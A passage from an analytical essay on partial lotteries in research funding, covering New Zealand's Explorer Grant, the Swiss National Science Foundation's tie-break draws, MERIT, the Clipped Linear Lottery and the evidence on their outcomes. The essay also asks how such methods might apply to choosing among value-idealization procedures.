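A low bar leaves more of the decision to chance. In the Royal Society's fellowship round, 217 of 239 eligible applications passed the threshold and 30 won. Reviewers rejected 22 applications, and 187 lost in the draw. The draw therefore accounted for 89 per cent of rejections, compared with 9 per cent in the first seven rounds of the Explorer Grant, which is also a partial lottery.

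If nearly all the applicants were excellent, a bar that let nearly all of them through was accurate. But a lottery is likely to waste grants when the pool includes many proposals that are not worth funding. Suppose 40 of 100 proposals are worth funding and there are ten grants. If the bar admits exactly those 40, all ten grants go to worthwhile projects. If it admits 80, including the 40 good ones, on average only five do.

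A funder that awards ten grants can tolerate five disappointing projects. If a lottery picks one of ten idealization procedures, having five mediocre ones in the pool might also be tolerable, but a single catastrophic one would create a 10 per cent chance of disaster.

A high bar, by contrast, shrinks the pool. If it leaves no more candidates than awards, as happened in New Zealand in 2016 and 2018, the reviewers have made the whole decision. Only one idealization procedure would be chosen, so the bar would have to be stricter to have this effect. But the secular committee could still raise objections until only its favourite was left, and each objection might sound prudent.

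A very high bar may leave nobody in the pool. A funder can then keep its money or run another round. People choosing an idealization procedure would also need to be willing to select nothing, which would be hard if they had promised to choose by a certain date or feared that a rival would act first. Lowering the bar just so the draw can go ahead would defeat the purpose of having a bar.

### When reviewers apply it unevenly

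The share of Explorer Grant applications that passed rose from 15 per cent in 2013 to 38 per cent in 2017, then fell to 17 per cent the following year. The rounds were small, and the proposals may have been better in some years than in others. But reviewers may instead have been stricter in some years, and the counts alone cannot show which.

Differences between panels in the same round can also make the outcome unfair, and the draw does not correct this. Liu and colleagues describe four panels of three reviewers each: two for biomedical research, one for clinical research and one for public health. Suppose two panels each receive 20 proposals of equal quality, and a lenient panel passes ten while a strict one passes four. Every proposal in the pool then has the same chance, but the lenient panel's field will on average win 71 per cent of the grants because it holds ten of the 14 places.

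The same could happen if one group examined procedures that extrapolate individuals, such as Fred with his boxes, and another examined procedures based on long group debates. A lenient group would let more of the procedures it examined into the pool, and would be more likely to let a dangerous one through.

Some of this unevenness comes from individual reviewers, and the voting rule determines how much their errors matter. Suppose each of three reviewers independently has a one-in-five chance of missing a serious flaw. A flawed candidate then passes about 10 per cent of the time if two votes are enough, but only 0.8 per cent of the time if all three must agree. If each reviewer also has a one-in-five chance of wrongly rejecting a sound candidate, that candidate passes 90 per cent of the time under majority voting but only 51 per cent under unanimity.

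A majority rule therefore suits the Explorer Grant, which exists to stop good ideas from failing because somebody finds them odd. Someone choosing an idealization procedure would probably accept losing half of the sound candidates for the lower risk, if a few remained. But the 0.8 per cent is optimistic, because reviewers with similar training may well miss the same flaw.

### One application each

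A second weak application adds little to a researcher's chances in an ordinary competition, but in a lottery any application that clears the bar is another chance to win. If five of the ten proposals in a pool will win, a researcher with one proposal has a 50 per cent chance of a grant, and a researcher with two has a 78 per cent chance of at least one. This gives people a reason to split one idea into two proposals or to submit something they care about less.

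The Explorer Grant allowed each lead investigator two applications until the 2026 round, when the council cut the limit to one. Each lead investigator can now have at most one entry in the draw. The limit does not cover ideas, so two colleagues could submit similar proposals and each lead one. Applicants can also submit similar proposals without colluding. Walsweer mentions that the Volkswagen Foundation had received some ideas in much the same form from several applicants even before it introduced the draw.

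This rule would be difficult to copy for idealization procedures. Researchers are easy to count, but a thousand-year debate, a 900-year debate and a thousand-year debate with a different voting rule might be three procedures or three versions of one. If governments or companies proposed the candidates, each could be limited to one, though allies could still propose near copies. If a single committee drew up the list, a limit on proposers would achieve nothing, and the committee would have to decide which procedures were too similar to enter separately.

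Two procedures that look similar on paper could also produce very different worlds, even if they differ only in a detail such as the order of the arguments. Nadia ended up with opposite values because she heard the same two arguments in a different order. A committee that merged two such procedures to keep the draw fair might discard the safe version and keep the disastrous one.

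## Setting the odds: equal chances, tie-breaks and weighted draws

Once a funder has formed its pool, it must decide what chance each proposal should have. The Explorer Grant gives every proposal in the pool the same chance, so one that all three reviewers admired is no more likely to win than one that barely passed. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) ranks its proposals and draws lots only among those it cannot separate at the funding line. Two newer designs, MERIT and the Clipped Linear Lottery, set the odds by formula. The same reviews can lead to very different odds under these rules, especially when there is only one award, as there would be in a draw among idealization procedures.

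### The Swiss tie-break

The SNSF's *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker* describes the foundation's pilot of a lottery between 2018 and 2020 in Postdoc.Mobility, a scheme that sends young researchers abroad for up to two years. Two panel members scored each proposal. The panel then discussed and ranked all but the clearly outstanding and clearly weak proposals. If the funding line ran through a group of proposals that the panel could not tell apart, the SNSF could draw lots among them.

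In *Using lotteries to allocate research funding*, Trentacosti (2021) interviewed Marco Bieri, who ran the pilot. He said panels sometimes had to choose between a few proposals at the funding line that they found virtually impossible to separate on the official criteria. A panel may then use irrelevant criteria or give too much weight to a relevant one. Some panel members worried at first that a lottery would damage the foundation's reputation, but Bieri thought their trust grew with experience.

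In 2021 the SNSF allowed lotteries in all its funding schemes. That March it used one for the first time in its main project grants, where the draw affected 9 of 278 proposals in mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering. Someone writes the number of each tied proposal on a slip of paper and puts each slip in an opaque capsule. The capsules are then drawn one by one from a clear bowl, on video, and the order in which they come out becomes the ranking. The SNSF tells applicants if a draw decided their case, so those who lose the draw learn that their proposals were good enough to fund.

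The foundation said the tied proposals had, in effect, exactly the same score. Few proposals tie in that strict sense, and which ones do depends on how the funder turns a panel's votes into a score.

### Turning votes into ranks

The simplest method is to average the votes, but the average depends partly on who voted. Panel members do not vote on proposals in which they have a conflict of interest. Suppose nine members of a panel give a proposal 5 out of 6 and a tenth, who marks everyone harshly, gives it 3, for an average of 4.8. If a conflict of interest means the harsh member cannot vote, the average is 5.0, and the proposal may overtake several rivals for a reason unrelated to its quality.

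Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, proposed a statistical model that corrects for this. If yᵢⱼ is the score that panel member j gives to proposal i, the model treats it as a sum:

yᵢⱼ = ȳ + θᵢ + λᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here ȳ is the average of all the scores, and θᵢ is how far proposal i's true quality is above or below that average. Member j's leaning when scoring proposal i is λᵢⱼ. It varies around νⱼ, the member's usual leaning, which is negative for a harsh marker and positive for a generous one. Random error is εᵢⱼ. Nobody can observe θ, λ or ε directly, but in the model each follows a bell curve.

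The method is Bayesian, which means that it starts from rough assumptions about the unknowns and revises them in the light of the votes. For example, Heyard and colleagues assume at the outset that about 95 per cent of panel members usually lean by no more than one point either way. A computer then generates thousands of complete sets of values for the unknowns, in which values that fit the votes well turn up more often. In each set it ranks the proposals by θ. A given proposal might come 14th in one set and 22nd in another, and the average of all these ranks is its expected rank (ER). The same quantity has a formula:

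ERᵢ = 1 + the sum, over every other proposal k, of Pr(θᵢ ≤ θₖ)

If a proposal has two rivals, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it is no better than the first and a 10 per cent chance that it is no better than the second, its expected rank is 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4.

Heyard and colleagues tested the method on simulated competitions where the true ranks were known and ten assessors scored fifty proposals. Over 500 repetitions, ranks based on simple averages were typically about 2.1 places out, while ranks from the model above were about 1.9 out, a modest improvement. The simulated assessors differed only in strictness and consistency, and no such model can correct a prejudice that the whole panel shares.

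The expected ranks also determine which proposals can enter the draw. The SNSF counts down the ranking until the money runs out, and the expected rank of the last affordable proposal becomes the provisional funding line. Each proposal has a 50 per cent credible interval, a range with an even chance of containing its true rank if the model's assumptions hold. The SNSF funds a proposal if its whole interval is better than the line and rejects it if its whole interval is worse. If the interval crosses the line, the proposal can go into the draw.

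Heyard and colleagues call the 50 per cent figure a political choice. Lotteries are controversial, and a narrow interval keeps the draw small. But if the interval leaves out equal probability at each end, a proposal that only just clears the line still has about a one-in-four chance of belonging on the other side. A 95 per cent interval would cut that to about one in forty but put many more proposals in the draw. The funder therefore has to decide how much doubt counts as a tie, because the answer cannot be derived from the model.

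### How often the SNSF draws lots

Heyard and colleagues applied the method to two past competitions to see what it would have recommended. In the February 2020 round of Postdoc.Mobility, five panels received 181 proposals, discussed 79 and had money for 32 of those. The method would have sent only eight proposals to a draw. In the humanities, social sciences and biology, the gap at the funding line was clear enough that no draw was needed. In medicine, the method would have funded five proposals, rejected five and held a draw among four for two fellowships. In science, technology, engineering and mathematics, it would have funded four, rejected ten and again held a draw among four for two fellowships.

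The second competition, in April 2020, had 353 project proposals in mathematics, the natural sciences and engineering, with the funding line at the 106th. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* applied the Swiss rule to the same data. Its percentages correspond to 99 proposals funded outright and 13 entered in a lottery for the last seven grants.

Panel members agreed far more in this second competition. Its four panels scored between 0.82 and 0.85 on a standard measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.31 to 0.50 for the fellowship panels. This is probably mainly because the fellowship figures cover only the middling proposals that reached discussion. As in the Australian data, reviewers mostly agreed about the best and worst proposals.

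Heyard, Ott and colleagues report in *A Bayesian Approach to Reduce Bias in the Ranking* that the foundation's Research Council decided to adopt the method in most schemes during 2022. Under the new procedure, described in the SNSF's *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*, panel members score proposals from 1 to 9 and see each other's scores only after everyone has voted. The Research Council then sets the funding line and decides whether to draw lots, so panel members no longer decide how many proposals are funded.

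An outside review, CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), found that 6 per cent of all submitted proposals had since gone into a draw, with shares ranging from zero in one scheme to 12 per cent in another. Horizons' *An almost fair system under stress* reports a similar 4.5 per cent for project applications. Some panel members had the impression that the share was a quarter or a third, which was too high on average but close to the truth for a few panels. In one fellowship panel, more than half the average scores lay within half a point of the line, and 29 per cent of the proposals it discussed went into the draw. In one project panel, only 12 per cent of the averages were that close, and the share was 1 per cent.

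The consultants also compared the results with a plain ranking by average score. The Bayesian method made little difference except to the size of the draw. Nearly every proposal that the SNSF had funded or rejected outright would have had the same result under the plain ranking. The Bayesian method sent 8.2 per cent of the proposals in this comparison into a draw, whereas exact ties in the averages would have sent only 1.3 per cent. Most of the additional proposals would otherwise have been funded or rejected outright, in roughly equal numbers.

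That difference still matters for proposals near the line. One panel member complained of cases in which six or seven proposals overlap but the better half is well ahead of the worse half. The Swiss draw gives all six or seven the same chance.

### Five proposals and two awards

Suppose a funder has two awards to give and five proposals, each with an estimate of its quality and a range around that estimate. The ranges are for quality instead of rank, which makes the arithmetic easier and leaves the logic the same. The table gives each proposal's chance of an award under the Swiss rule and the two newer designs.

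| Proposal | Estimate | Range | Swiss rule | MERIT | Clipped Linear Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.4 | 5.0 to 5.8 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| B | 4.8 | 4.3 to 5.3 | 33% | 50% | 43% |
| C | 4.7 | 4.2 to 5.2 | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| D | 4.6 | 4.1 to 5.1 | 33% | 50% | 23% |
| E | 3.5 | 3.0 to 4.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the Swiss rule, the line is at 4.8, the second-highest estimate. The funder gives A an award because its whole range is above 4.8, and rejects E because its whole range is below it. The ranges of B, C and D all include 4.8, so these three enter a draw for the remaining award, each with a one-in-three chance.

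### MERIT

MERIT sets the odds using only the ranges, so having the highest estimate does not improve A's odds. Any two of A, B, C and D could be the best two because their ranges all overlap. E's range lies entirely below the others, so E cannot be among the best two.

As in the earlier coin toss between two proposals, the aim is to do as well as possible under the least favourable ranking. If the funder chooses A and B, the best two might be C and D, and it would fund neither. Under the Swiss odds, the worst case is that the best two are among B, C and D, which each have a one-in-three chance, so the funder picks two-thirds of one top proposal on average. If all four proposals have a 50 per cent chance, the average is one top proposal, whichever two are best. No other odds do as well in the worst case, because raising A's chance, for example, leaves less chance for the other three, which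 might include the best two.

Many funders would be reluctant to toss a coin between A and B, because A's estimate is well above B's. MERIT makes sense for a funder who trusts the ranges but not the estimates inside them. A funder who also trusts the estimates would ignore useful information by using it.

MERIT also ensures that a proposal never wins while a clearly stronger one loses, meaning one whose whole range lies above the winner's. A fundable-pool lottery doesn't ensure this, so if A and E had both passed the bar in New Zealand, E could have won and A lost.

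Calculating the odds is hard in a large competition because there are many possible sets of best proposals. The computer starts with a few possible rankings and finds the best odds for those. It then searches for a ranking under which these odds do worse than expected, adds that ranking to its list and recalculates. When it can no longer find such a ranking, the odds are final. This takes less than five minutes on an ordinary laptop, even for more than 11,000 conference papers.

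Where the ranges overlap in more complicated ways, MERIT can give the proposals in a draw different chances. In one test on conference papers, these ran from 16 to 83 per cent. On the 353 Swiss project proposals, its result was almost the same as the Swiss rule's. It funded 100 proposals outright and entered 12 in a draw for the other six grants, each with a 50 per cent chance. The choice between the two rules matters much more when reviewers' assessments leave many proposals too close to separate.

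Under both rules, adding an award can reduce a proposal's chance of winning. Suppose either of two proposals could be the best, and they draw for one award with an even chance each. With a second award, the stronger of the two may be certain to belong in the top two, so it wins outright. The other must then draw for the remaining award against two further proposals that could be second best, and its chance falls to one in three. In the Swiss project data, under the Swiss rule, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75 to 52 per cent.

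### The jump at the edge of the draw

In the five-proposal example, D has a one-in-three chance under the Swiss rule because its range reaches past the line at 4.8. D would have the same chance if its range ended at 4.81, but if it ended at 4.79, D would have no chance and B and C would each have a one-in-two chance. One reviewer's slight change of mind could make that difference, which is awkward for a method meant to stop tiny differences in scores from deciding who wins.

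*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* measures these jumps in real reviews of the Swiss projects and of papers from two machine-learning conferences. For each dataset, the researchers searched for the one-point change in a single review that shifted the odds most. When 10 per cent of candidates received awards, that change moved a candidate's chance by 31 to 47 percentage points under MERIT and by 53 to 92 points under the Swiss rule.

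These are the worst cases in sets containing hundreds or thousands of candidates, so we can infer little from them about how often an ordinary applicant would face such a jump. The researchers also built the ranges by leaving out one reviewer at a time, whereas the SNSF uses its Bayesian model, so the 92-point figure does not apply to SNSF competitions as the foundation runs them. But the jumps evidently happen with real scores as well as invented ones.

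### The Clipped Linear Lottery

The remedy in *Smooth Partial Lotteries* is to make each candidate's chance rise gradually with its score. In the Clipped Linear Lottery, a candidate with score u has this chance:

chance = w × u + b, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1

The funder chooses the slope w, which determines how much an extra point affects the chance of an award. The number b is the same for everyone, and the funder raises or lowers it until the chances add up to the number of awards.

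The paper's example has four candidates and two awards, with w = 2 and b = −0.6. A candidate who scores 0.4 has a chance of 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2, and one who scores 0.7 has a chance of 0.8. Anyone who scores 0.3 or below has no chance, and anyone who scores 0.8 or above is certain to win. The four candidates' chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, which add up to two, the number of awards.

The last column of the table uses a slope of 1, so an extra point of quality raises the chance of winning by up to 100 percentage points. A is certain to win, and B, C and D have different chances even though their estimates are close. Halving the slope would lower A's chance to 76 per cent and give B, C and D chances of 46, 41 and 36 per cent. A very steep slope amounts to funding by rank, and a flat one gives everybody the same chance.

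The slope also limits how much one review can change the odds. Suppose one of D's five reviewers raises their score by a point, which raises D's average from 4.6 to 4.8. With a slope of 1, D's chance rises from about 23 to 37.5 per cent. B and C lose about 6 percentage points each, and A loses 2.5, so A is no longer certain to win. A candidate's chance can never change by more than the slope times the change in its average score, and the other candidates' combined chance changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

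Under the Swiss rule, the same change would have left D's chance at one in three, because D was already in the draw and stayed there. The Clipped Linear Lottery avoids rare large jumps by letting every small difference change the odds slightly. That may bring back arguments over tenths of a point, which panels were supposed to avoid by leaving close groups to chance. *Smooth Partial Lotteries* leaves it to later research whether panels would argue less.

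Gradual odds can also conflict with MERIT's rule about clearly weaker proposals. If every range is extremely narrow and none overlap, MERIT must fund strictly by rank. Suppose there are two awards, and a tiny change in a score makes the second and third proposals trade places. One proposal's chance then drops from certainty to zero. *Smooth Partial Lotteries* recommends a method like MERIT to funders who doubt that the numbers on the review scale mean much, and the Clipped Linear Lottery to funders who mainly want to limit the effect of any single review.

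### One award

Now suppose the five candidates are idealization procedures, E has failed the filter and the choosers can adopt only one procedure. Under the Swiss rule, the line moves up to A's estimate of 5.4. No other procedure's range reaches 5.4, so A wins without a draw. The Clipped Linear Lottery with a slope of 1 gives A a 77 per cent chance, B 17 per cent, C 7 per cent and D none. MERIT gives each of the four a 25 per cent chance.

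MERIT gives equal chances here because, with one award, the worst case is that the best procedure is the one with the lowest chance. With one award, it therefore always holds an equal draw among the candidates that no other candidate clearly beats. The chances can also change abruptly. If the lower end of A's range rose from 5.0 to 5.35, A would clearly beat all the others and its chance would rise from 25 to 100 per cent. *A Principled Approach* proves that MERIT avoids the most extreme kind of instability, but the proof doesn't cover choosing a single winner, since changing one candidate can rightly change which is best.

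Both MERIT and the Swiss rule also favour candidates that are poorly understood. Suppose procedure F has an estimate of only 4.0 but a range from 2.0 to 6.0, because the choosers have little idea what it would do. Under the Swiss rule, F's range includes the line at 5.4, so F enters a draw with A and has an even chance of winning. B is excluded, although its estimate is higher and its range is narrower. Under MERIT, F has the same one-in-five chance as A, B, C and D. This is harmless for grants, where a funder may be glad to take a chance on a project like F, but it is worrying for idealization procedures, because a wide range may include a catastrophe.

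### Choosing the odds for procedures

Equal odds discard any ranking of the procedures that pass the filter. This is reasonable if the choosers can recognise an unacceptable procedure but have no ranking of the rest that they trust, or if they suspect that their ranking mostly expresses their own values, as the secular committee's might. Equal odds are also practical when the choosers are rivals, because there are no weights to bargain over.

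The rivals could still bargain over the list, since adding near copies of a procedure raises its chances. They could instead draw a kind of procedure first and then a version of it, so that four versions of the thousand-year debate would together have the same chance as a single procedure that supplies full information. But how they sorted the procedures into kinds would affect the odds as much as any weights.

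A tie-break needs a ranking that the choosers mostly trust. Funders have one, at least for the best and worst proposals, because reviewers agree about those. Idealization procedures might be ranked by how much their results depend on accidents such as the order of the arguments. A tie-break based on a good ranking would often pick a winner without a draw, which would be fine. But if the ranking were poor, honest uncertainty ranges would be so wide that nearly every procedure would enter the draw with equal odds, much as if there had been no ranking.

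Weighted odds are harder to set because the distances between scores have to measure something. Suppose two judges rank three procedures in the same order, but one scores them 9, 8 and 1 and the other scores them 9, 2 and 1. In a Clipped Linear Lottery with a slope of 0.1, the second procedure has a 45 per cent chance on the first judge's scores and a 13 per cent chance on the other's. Funders might settle such a difference by checking how projects with those scores turned out. Nobody can do this for idealization procedures, and if Carlsmith is right, there may be nothing for the distances to measure.

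The scores could instead be estimates of how likely each procedure is to be catastrophic, which at least have a clear meaning. But choosers who believe these estimates, and have no other reason to prefer one procedure to another, should choose the safest procedure without a draw.

Weighted odds make most sense when the scores measure how many people support each procedure. If 50 per cent of people support one procedure, 30 per cent another and 20 per cent a third, the choosers could use those shares as the odds by running a Clipped Linear Lottery with a slope of 1. A procedure that preserves the religious woman's faith would then become more likely to be chosen as more people supported it, whereas under equal odds her chance of keeping her faith was the same whether a thousand people or a billion shared it. Near copies also distort the odds less, because a new version of the thousand-year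 debate would mostly take support from the old one. But support is no evidence that a procedure is safe, since people may sincerely prefer one that would end in disaster.

None of these rules can replace a filter, because each always produces a winner, however bad the candidates are. Without a filter, E would be certain to win under any of them if A, B, C and D dropped out of the example. The choosers therefore have to apply the filter before they set the odds, and accept that a procedure that narrowly passes may have a one-in-four chance while one that narrowly fails has none. A procedure screened out as catastrophic should not have even a small chance, though a grant applicant could call such a sharp cutoff unfair.

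## Judging the results of grant lotteries

Funders have now run partial lotteries long enough for researchers to study the results. Researchers have mostly asked applicants what they thought of the draw, compared grant recipients before and after a funder introduced it, and counted the papers that winners later published. Much of this evidence comes from the funders themselves and concerns small grants.

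### Whether applicants accept the draw

The Health Research Council of New Zealand emailed an anonymous survey to 325 people who had applied for an Explorer Grant between 2013 and 2019, and 126 answered. Liu and colleagues report that 63 per cent of respondents thought a lottery was an acceptable way to award these grants, while 25 per cent did not and the rest were unsure. Only 40 per cent thought a lottery would be acceptable for other kinds of grant, and 37 per cent thought it would not.

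Winners were more likely than losing applicants to answer the survey and to approve of the lottery. The council surveyed the 2013–2018 applicants after they knew their results, but the 2019 applicants while they were still waiting for theirs. The 2019 approval figure in this table comes from subtracting the earlier applicants' answers from the totals.

| Applicants | Asked | Answered | Found the lottery acceptable |
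|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2018, rejected by reviewers | 199 | 48 (24%) | 21 (44%) |
| 2013–2018, lost in the draw | 14 | 5 (36%) | 3 (60%) |
| 2013–2018, won | 38 | 23 (61%) | 18 (78%) |
| 2019, still waiting | 74 | 50 (68%) | 37 (74%) |

Among the earlier applicants who answered, 55 per cent approved. If those who didn't answer felt the same as respondents with the same result, approval among all the earlier applicants was about 50 per cent. The 74 per cent approval from 2019 is probably a better guide to what people think of the method itself, since nobody in that group yet knew whether it had helped them. But everyone surveyed had chosen to apply to a scheme that openly used a lottery, so the council did not hear from researchers who stayed away because of it.

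Some respondents thought a lottery was appropriate for Explorer Grants as long as the proposals in it were of equal merit. For other kinds of grant, ten respondents suggested funding the outstanding proposals directly and holding a lottery only among the remaining fundable ones. In an earlier survey of Australian researchers, 43 per cent said they would accept a lottery among proposals that a panel had marked "possibly fund".

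The Volkswagen Foundation's figures look much better, but its outside evaluators, Dagmar Simon and Martina Röbbecke, surveyed only people who had won grants under "Experiment!". According to Knoke, 92 per cent of respondents said that the partly random procedure promotes equal opportunity, and 88 per cent said that it avoids conflicts of interest and unconscious bias. More than 5,000 researchers applied over the life of the programme and the foundation funded 183 projects, so the survey left out most applicants. The New Zealand results suggest that unsuccessful applicants would have been less enthusiastic.

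Ulrike Bischler, who ran the programme, later told other funders that some jurors had doubts at first but all came to favour the procedure, and that no applicant complained. DORA, an organisation that works to reform research assessment, reported her talk in *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*. Her account is mildly encouraging, although applicants may be reluctant to complain to a foundation they hope will fund them next time.

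In 2023 the University of Leeds tried a draw for small internal grants to improve its research culture. Davies and Ingram, in *Sceptics and champions*, report that reviewers rejected 14 of 26 eligible applications, funded six outright and entered the other six in a draw that could fund only one. Of the twelve applicants who answered questions afterwards, seven said the draw had made no difference to their decision to apply, and three said it had discouraged them. One of those three was frustrated that a lower-scoring proposal could win. Twelve respondents are too few to show how common such views are, but they include some people who nearly did not apply, whom a survey of winners would probably miss.

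Approval afterward would be even less informative for idealization procedures. If the drawn procedure left everyone captivated by one terrible idea, nearly everyone surveyed would approve of the procedure. Those choosing it would have to ask people beforehand, as the council did in 2019, while people's answers still came from their present values.

### Who applies and who wins

Women submitted one in six of the proposals that the Volkswagen Foundation funded before it introduced the draw, and one in four afterwards. Simon and Röbbecke attribute the increase to career stage. The draw helped early-career researchers, and women are better represented among them than among professors, who are mostly men.

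This explanation is plausible but may not be complete. Knoke says that one in four was also roughly the share of women among applicants. If the pool had the same share and the jury still gave one in six of its awards to women, drawing half the awards from the pool would have given women about 21 per cent of the total, not 25. Either the jury also began to choose more women, or women were more common in the pool than among applicants, or chance raised their share. More women applied in the last rounds, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison harder to interpret.

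The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has produced more data. In 2022 it began a three-year trial with its Small Research Grants, which are worth up to £10,000. Every application above a quality threshold has an equal chance of being funded. The Academy's *‘Promising’ results from first year of innovative grant awarding trial* (2023) reports 1,702 applications in the first two rounds, 32 per cent more than in the year before. Applicants from ethnic minorities won 27 per cent of the grants, up from 18 per cent. The Academy warned that results from later rounds might differ.

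The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that the number of applicants had risen by about 70 per cent. Before the trial, Asian and British Asian researchers submitted 13 per cent of applications and won 11 per cent of awards. During the trial, they submitted 19 per cent and won 17 per cent. Their share of awards was two percentage points below their share of applications in both periods, so nearly all the increase in their share of awards came from the increase in their share of applications.

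Slightly earlier figures show a larger change. In Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025), the Academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, said that non-white researchers' share of applications had risen from 25 to 35 per cent and their share of awards from 19 to 34 per cent. The gap between the two shares therefore fell from six percentage points to one. The two sets of figures use different categories and probably cover different rounds, so it is unclear how much the draw changed the results. Shah said he had expected the lottery to change who won, but not who applied.

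The rise in applications could have had other causes, such as a general increase in demand for research money. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change ...* (2025), Thomas, Barnett and Emond (who works for the Academy) allowed for this by comparing the small grants with two of the Academy's fellowship schemes. If applications had risen equally for both, the draw would probably not have been the reason. Instead, they found about 500 additional applicants a year for the small grants, with a disproportionate rise among Asian and British Asian researchers. The method assumes that the schemes would have followed the same trend without the draw, which is uncertain because fellowships and £10,000 grants attract different people.

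In 2023 the Natural Environment Research Council, a British public funder, replaced two of its schemes with Pushing the Frontiers, which funds the top-rated applications and can draw lots among those in the next band down. NERC (2025) compared four rounds under the old schemes with four under the new one, each set covering about 605 applications. White applicants' lead in success rate over other applicants fell from about 16 percentage points to about nine. The gaps by sex and disability also shrank. None of these changes was statistically significant, and there was a one-in-eight chance that all three gaps would shrink by luck.

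NERC's analysts worked out what other draws from the same pool might have produced. On average, they would have left an ethnicity gap of about 12 points, so about three points of the seven-point improvement came from chance. Only about 60 applicants under the new scheme were from ethnic minorities, so two extra awards could account for those three points. The organisers at Leeds planned to repeat the draw if it favoured a privileged group, but they did not need to.

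The analysts also simulated wider draws and found that even one among all the applications that reviewers had rated fundable would have done little to narrow the gaps. Most of the difference must therefore have arisen before the draw, because reviewers were biased or the applications themselves differed. This supports the earlier worry that the secular committee could favour its own values when deciding which procedures passed the filter. On this evidence, a fair draw afterwards would correct very little of that bias.

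### Whether a draw saves time

There is only weak evidence that a lottery saves applicants time, although the idea is still popular and The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) offers it as a reason to use one. In the New Zealand survey, 75 per cent said knowing about the lottery made no difference to the time they spent on their proposal, and 16 per cent said they spent less. Liu and colleagues think most saw no difference because they still had to convince reviewers before they could enter the draw. The median estimate of time spent was ten days, but some respondents said they found it hard to remember, perhaps because the application could have been five years old.

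Reviewers may save more time. In the year before its draw, Leeds asked 20 reviewers to score each proposal on ten criteria and then attend a meeting. With the draw, it used 14 reviewers, assigned two to each proposal instead of three, and asked them six yes-or-no questions about each one. The number of unfinished reviews fell from 15 to none. But Leeds could have shortened its questionnaire without a lottery, and the draw decided only who got the last grant.

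The British Academy also wanted to reduce its reviewers' workload, and the head of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps to pay for the grants, said it had. But applications rose from about 600 a round before the trial to more than 1,100 in a recent round, so total reviewing time fell only if the time per review dropped by more than about 45 per cent. Deciding whether a proposal clears a threshold is quicker than ranking it, but perhaps not by that much.

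The Academy's lottery led more researchers to apply. If a lottery among idealization procedures similarly led rival governments to submit many more candidates, it could make screening harder.

### Whether the drawn projects are worse

The main objection to a lottery is that it wastes information. At a Volkswagen Foundation conference in December 2022, critics argued that scientific quality must always come first and that a funder who gives up choosing by quality risks being arbitrary. Coe's *Metascience comes of age*, a commentary on British research policy, gives a more precise version of the objection. If reviewers can put two applications in order, even 0.2 of a mark apart, there must be some difference between them, and a funder who may ignore 0.2 of a mark has no clear reason not to ignore one mark, or ten.

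The answer to Coe's question depends on how much the marks would change if other reviewers had read the same applications. If a different panel would reverse the order almost half the time, the funder learns very little from a difference of 0.2. A different panel would probably keep the same order when the difference is ten marks, so a funder can ignore the small difference without ignoring the large one. Coe is right that there is no natural threshold above which a difference counts, and the Swiss foundation had the same problem when it chose the width of its credible intervals.

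Bischler replied to the critics that 60 per cent of the projects the jury chose in the Volkswagen programme led to publications, as did 60 per cent of those chosen by lot. According to DORA's account, the groups were also similar in patents and career effects. One strength of the comparison is that both groups came from the same pool in the same years.

Even so, the comparison is rough. A project that produces one forgettable paper counts the same as one that changes a field. The groups were also small. If each contained 60 projects, a 60 per cent success rate in both would still be compatible with a true difference of about 17 percentage points in either direction. The result suggests that the jury could not pick much better than chance among proposals that had passed the screening, but because both groups contained only such proposals, it does not show whether the rejected ones deserved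 rejection.

The Explorer Grant allowed a proper experiment, because only chance separated the winners in the pool from the losers. The Health Economics Research Centre at the University of Oxford took part in a study that followed 88 of these researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95 per cent credible interval 0.67 to 1.39), and their citation rate was 1.06 times as high (0.79 to 1.43). A grant might therefore have reduced a researcher's publications by a third or increased them by more than a third.

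Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, called the results inconclusive. The study compared people who won money in a draw with people who lost in the same draw, so it tested whether a grant made the winners more productive. It did not test whether a panel would have chosen better, which is what the critics ask. The inconclusive results are also a reason for caution about the Volkswagen figures. If publication counts are too noisy to show the effect of having a grant at all, they are unlikely to show that a jury's choices were slightly better than a random selection.

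The strongest recent evidence for the critics is Wang's study of 10,625 rejected conference papers, in which filling a few extra places by average review score worked better than filling them by lot. Wang measured success by citation percentile, the share of submissions from the same year that a paper outperformed in citations over the next two years. Choosing by score beat the lottery by an average of 10.7 percentile points when the extra places equalled 1 per cent of the papers already accepted, and by 6.6 points when they equalled 10 per cent.

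Wang could not find citation records for about three in ten of the rejected papers. The advantage at 10 per cent would be between 5 and 10 points whether all of these papers performed as badly as possible, all performed at the average, or none was ever cited, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a favourable assumption about them. But the result concerns averages, and an unusual paper that transforms its field adds very little to an average percentile. Wang warns that finding no difference in the average doesn't rule out a difference among exceptional papers.

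This lottery also differs from the ones that funders run. Wang's pool included the worst papers but not the best, which the conference had already taken out. A funder's reviewers remove the worst proposals before the draw and, in a fundable-pool lottery, leave in the best. Scores can therefore be very useful in Wang's pool simply because they help the conference avoid bad papers, a benefit that funders already get from screening.

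Suppose 60 of 100 rejected papers are weak and will reach the 30th percentile on average, while the other 40 are sound and will average the 55th. Papers drawn by lottery from all 100 will average the 40th percentile. If the scores only distinguish weak papers from sound ones, papers chosen by score will average the 55th, a gain of 15 points. But if a filter removes the weak papers first, a lottery among the remaining 40 will also average the 55th, so choosing by score will add nothing.

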